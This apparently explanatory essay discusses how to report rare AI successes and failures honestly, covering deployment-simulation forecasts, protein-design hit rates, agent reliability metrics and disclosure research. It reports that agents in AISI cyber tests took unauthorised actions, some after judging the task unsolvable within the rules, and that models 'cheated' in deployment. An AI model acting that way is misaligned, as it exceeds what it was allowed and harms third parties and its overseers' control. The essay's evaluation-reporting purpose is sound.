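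OpenAI has gone further towards measuring real exposure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' past conversations with ChatGPT, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After release, they measured the rate again in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. Over a billion conversations, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000.

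A claim about danger should give a rate and a population and say how wrong the forecast was, as this one does. It still can't cover the rarest events, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. Something that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among 1.3 million.

Multiplying a failure rate by exposure can mislead if the two come from different settings. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. That rate would predict 82 million attacks on strangers in a billion ordinary conversations, which is absurd because ordinary users aren't running hacking exercises with the safeguards off. The total also leaves out severity, and one successful attack on a hospital matters more than ten thousand wrong film recommendations. If the AI replaces an older method, the fair comparison is with the harm that method caused.

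With those conditions, the argument holds because a harm that has already happened can't be thrown away like a bad patch, not simply because harm is worse than success is good. Rarity is a better excuse when people can catch the bad output first, as the maintainer did when he refused the malicious code, because a rare problem that someone usually catches does very little damage. It is a worse excuse when an attacker can keep trying until the safeguards fail. The rate for ordinary users then doesn't matter much, since the attacker chooses the queries.

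### When "it happened once" is the right headline

A single case deserves a headline if people had reason to doubt that it could happen at all, or if one occurrence is enough to cause a disaster. AISI gave the first reason for publicising its incident, writing that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". The small number of runs supports this. If the chance of such behaviour had been one in a million per run, only about one in 8,000 sets of 122 runs would have produced a case, so the behaviour can't have been anywhere near that rare under those conditions. By contrast, one case in a billion conversations would have been good evidence that the behaviour was extremely rare in them.

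The same headline misleads if readers take the case to be typical, or if they would not guess the test conditions. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, wrote that the models "went rogue", but also gave the figure of 10 runs in 122. Scientific American reported that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence of harm. Readers also needed to know that the testers had allowed internet access and disabled safeguards, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The institute disclosed all of this, and added that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

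Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A report of only what Claude did to real computers would be true, but readers would naturally assume that Claude had been told the computers were real. The writer could correct that mistake by adding "after testers told it that it was in a simulation", but not by adding how often the incidents happened.

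## How to report a rare success fairly

A writer who wants to add the right few words to a claim has to know what they are, and that depends largely on what the testers did before and during the runs. Someone planning to announce a success should take these steps in order:

1. Fix the tasks before running anything. Write down the tasks, what will count as success and how many attempts each task gets. The number of attempts matters because people tend to stop when something works. If testers stop at the first success and report one success over the number of tries, a model with a 2% success rate will on average appear to have a rate of 8%.
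2. Log every attempt. Software should do this automatically, because nobody remembers all the runs with a bad prompt. Runs that crash stay in the log, and any rule for leaving them out of the count belongs in the original plan.
3. State successes over attempts, with an interval. For the invented company that is 2 of 100, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 7%. If there were several tasks, say how many the model completed at least once.
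4. State the cost, the human help and the model version. The cost should cover all the attempts, including the failures. Help includes choosing the problem and sorting good outputs from bad ones afterwards.
5. Say how you chose the example you show, as OpenAI did when it labelled GPT-2's unicorn story as the result of ten tries.
6. Put the success rate in the headline or the first sentence, since many people read no further.

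A reporter who repeats someone else's claim can't take the first two steps, but can ask for the number of attempts. If the company won't give it, the reporter can write "the company did not say how many attempts it made," which is short enough for any article.

### The repair at three lengths

The invented company's original headline might be "Our model repaired a fault that defeated engineers for years". Adding the five words "in 2 of 100 attempts" would make it fair.

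For anything longer, the company needs facts that its announcement left out. Suppose the 100 attempts cost $400 and automatic tests picked out the good patches. A social media post could then cover most of the steps in 49 words:

> Version 3 of our model repaired a software fault that engineers had failed to fix for years. It succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts, which cost $400 in total. Nobody helped it, and we used automatic tests to identify the working patches. We show the shorter of the two. We haven't tried other faults yet.

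A paper needs about 100 words:

> We chose the fault, the tests and the number of attempts before the first run. Version 3 of our model made 100 attempts with the same prompt and a limit of 30 minutes each, and nobody intervened. Two attempts (2%, 95% interval 0.5% to 7%) produced a patch that passed every test. The 100 attempts cost $400, or $200 per working patch, and an engineer spent three hours reviewing the two patches. We excluded no attempts. The appendix contains all 100 logs, the prompt and both patches. We tested one fault, so these results don't show how often the model would repair others.

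A company that made no plan can't truthfully write the first sentence. It could instead write that its staff tried several prompts beforehand and didn't count those runs.

### Where OpenAI put its 11%

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins. In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate the shapes of small proteins that might attach to them. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN proposed amino acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialised models helped select candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

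OpenAI published that figure, but not in the most prominent places. Its page, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, gives no rate in the headline or in the key findings at the top. The key findings state that proteins GPT-6.2 helped to design "showed evidence of binding, or attachment, across five targets". The 35 and the 322 appear only in the detailed results. An outside summary, UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, has the rate in its headline.

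OpenAI could have written "35 of 322 proteins" by adding three words. Readers could still have misunderstood "across five targets", because the successes were spread very unevenly. Of the 35 binders, 18 were for one target, an immune protein called IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA.

OpenAI did say in its key findings that the specialised models helped. Biologists may care more about that help than about the rate, since it means GPT-6.2 designed the shapes but didn't carry out the whole process. An 11% hit rate is also useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates and keep the few that bind. Leaving the rate out of the opening was a lapse, but calling it deception would be unfair, because the company published the number and specialists would not have assumed that most designs worked.

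The same announcement shows how a company could mislead people even with a rate in its headline. GPT-6.2's main result was 11%, but other experiments gave different figures. Infobae reports that 128 of 182 redesigned antibodies bound their target (70%), as did 75 of 88 new sequences for known proteins that bind MDM2 (85%). For another target, PD-1, only 8 of 59 did (14%). A press office told to include a rate could truthfully choose 85%. A headline therefore has to give the rate for the claim it makes, which here was that the models can design new proteins.

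A hit rate depends on how strictly researchers filter designs before laboratory tests and on how they define binding. OpenAI makes this point when it acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher hit rates. Suppose a model makes 1,000 designs, of which 50 would bind. A laboratory that tests them all gets a 5% hit rate. If a program first discards 800 designs, including 10 that would bind, the hit rate rises to 20%, although the model's designs are the same. A fair report should include the number of designs the filter removed.

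Readers should also be careful about comparing OpenAI's figure with one for Anthropic's Claude. Adaptyv Bio, the laboratory that tested Claude's designs, found that 354 of 1,320 bound their targets, or 26.8%. It left out one target because the measurements were poor. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* gave both numbers in its first sentence, as it should have. But the higher rate doesn't show that Claude is the better protein designer, because Claude used existing protein-design tools while GPT-6.2 generated the shapes itself, and the two experiments used different sets of targets.

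### Tools for a longer report

VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist for researchers who test a named language model on a practical task. Gringras and Salahshoor proposed version 1.2 after finding that papers often leave out the model's settings. These settings include the exact model, whether its reasoning mode was on, which tools and surrounding software it had, how the testers worded the prompt, and how much randomness they allowed in its answers. Medical researchers already have longer reporting standards, including one with 19 main items and 50 sub-items for language models that make clinical predictions. VERSIO-AI is meant as a small addition to such standards, or to stand alone where none applies.

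With the checklist, a reader can see that a paper omitted something, but not whether the omission affected the result. Gringras and Salahshoor designed it mainly to stop people from reading one weak model's failure as a failure of AI in general. It should work equally well for successes, where readers tend to assume that the version on sale did the task in the ordinary way. A company also needs its log of attempts, because even a complete description of the settings doesn't show how often the model failed under them.

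For agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* offers twelve measures, several of which concern consistency. To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, calculate (2p − 1)², and average this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

The invented company's model would score 0.92 for outcome consistency on its one fault because it almost always fails. A model that repaired the fault in 98 of 100 attempts would get the same score, so outcome consistency is useful only when reported with the success rate. Pass^k, the chance of succeeding k times in a row, is better for an advertisement because an agent can't score well on it by failing every time.

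Other measures cover how an agent reaches its results. Trajectory consistency compares the agent's actions and their order across runs, which matters to anyone who audits its work. Resource consistency falls as cost or time varies more between runs. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance, such as a reworded instruction or a tool that stops responding, divided by its ordinary accuracy. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety is scored separately because averaging it with the others could hide a rare catastrophe.

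The researchers applied the measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, and the leading companies' models were similarly unreliable. These results predate the models of autumn 2026.

At least for outcome consistency, flat scores are compatible with METR's finding that models become dependable at tasks they once did only sometimes. As a model goes from never succeeding at a task to succeeding half the time and then to always succeeding, its score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, because always failing is as consistent as always succeeding. If models keep mastering old tasks while starting to succeed occasionally at harder ones, their average consistency can stay flat while they become more useful.

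### Does it help to admit cherry-picking?

A company might prefer to show its best result and say openly that it is the best. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis argues that this can't mislead a listener who reasons by Bayes' rule and knows how the speaker chose what to report, because the listener can correct for the selection. Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind" and warns speakers not to assume that everyone already knows how they filter their evidence.

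The argument is sound, but the speaker has to disclose enough for the listener to make the correction. From "This is our best result", nobody can tell whether it was the best of 3 attempts or of 3,000. "We made 100 attempts and would have published any success" is much better, though readers still have to guess the success rate. The listener then has to make the correction, and experiments suggest that people often correct too little.

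Marketing researchers Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis tested disclaimers for the FTC in the early 2000s. They showed people advertisements in which customers described impressive results. Some versions prominently said that the results weren't typical. Others warned more strongly that the testimonials came from a few people and that the reader was unlikely to do as well. Neither warning did enough to stop people from taking the results as representative. The FTC relied on this research when it tightened its guidance on such disclaimers in 2009, though it didn't rule out that a strong disclaimer could work in a particular advertisement.

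Disclosure can also change what the speaker does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only from a distance. Advisers who could look more closely gave them a figure. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if the estimators did.

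The estimators' own averages in the three conditions were about $14, $17 and $18. Those who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than the estimators who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and because the warning made them feel freer to mislead. A company that has written "selected examples" under its demo might likewise feel free to choose more extreme ones.

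Later, more encouraging work by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, having to disclose it made more of them avoid it. Companies that had to publish their failures might similarly be less inclined to promote a system that succeeds 2% of the time as a finished product.

In both the testimonial and coin experiments, people learned that they should discount what they heard, but not by how much. A count such as "in 2 of 100 attempts" gives them the success rate, so they don't have to work out a correction. Neither experiment tested such a count, but for a company deciding what to put under a demo, a count is probably better than a warning.

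### Secrets, early results and lost attention

A company can publish the number of attempts without publishing the full logs. Companies can reasonably object that the logs would reveal trade secrets. The logs may also contain prompts, customers' code or details of unfixed security flaws. The count reveals very little of this. Anthropic disclosed the number and total cost of the runs in its OpenBSD search, and OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems its model had tried for the October mathematics release. A company can also show the logs to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Without the auditor, readers have to take the count on trust, but a false count would be a lie, which is riskier for a company than an omission.

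Some early results have no meaningful success rate. A researcher may have changed the prompt every few runs, or the model may have succeeded on its only attempt, which even a model with a 5% success rate does one time in 20. An honest report then gives a short history of the attempts, such as "our first success, after about 60 attempts with several prompts".

If the task is easy to repeat, the researcher can also freeze the settings and count only new attempts. For a model like the invented company's, there is a 67% chance that 20 new attempts would all fail, so 20 would probably not be enough. Twenty failures would still be worth reporting, since they would suggest a success rate below about 14%. For a proof of a famous conjecture, a repeat may tell people nothing new, and it is more useful to report the number of earlier attempts and the expert's part in the work.

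The hardest objection to answer is that a careful speaker loses attention to less careful rivals. "In 2 of 100 attempts" will make some readers lose interest, and a company that reports its failures may lose customers to competitors that don't. One company can't solve this alone. Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors and reviewers to enforce their checklist, and funders to make grants conditional on it. Newspapers could also routinely note when a company hasn't given a count. Staying silent would then do companies more harm, and those with good success rates would have a reason to publish them.

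Until then, partial candour is better than none. Davis illustrates this with a model society that has nine relevant facts, of which three favour one side, three favour the other and three are neutral. When partisans suppress the other side's facts, decision quality is 2.58, compared with a maximum of 3.17. When each person can safely report only one inconvenient fact, it rises to 3.03. Davis warns that the model's assumptions are invented. The improvement also depends on people reporting different facts, so if every AI company admitted the same harmless failure, the public would learn very little.
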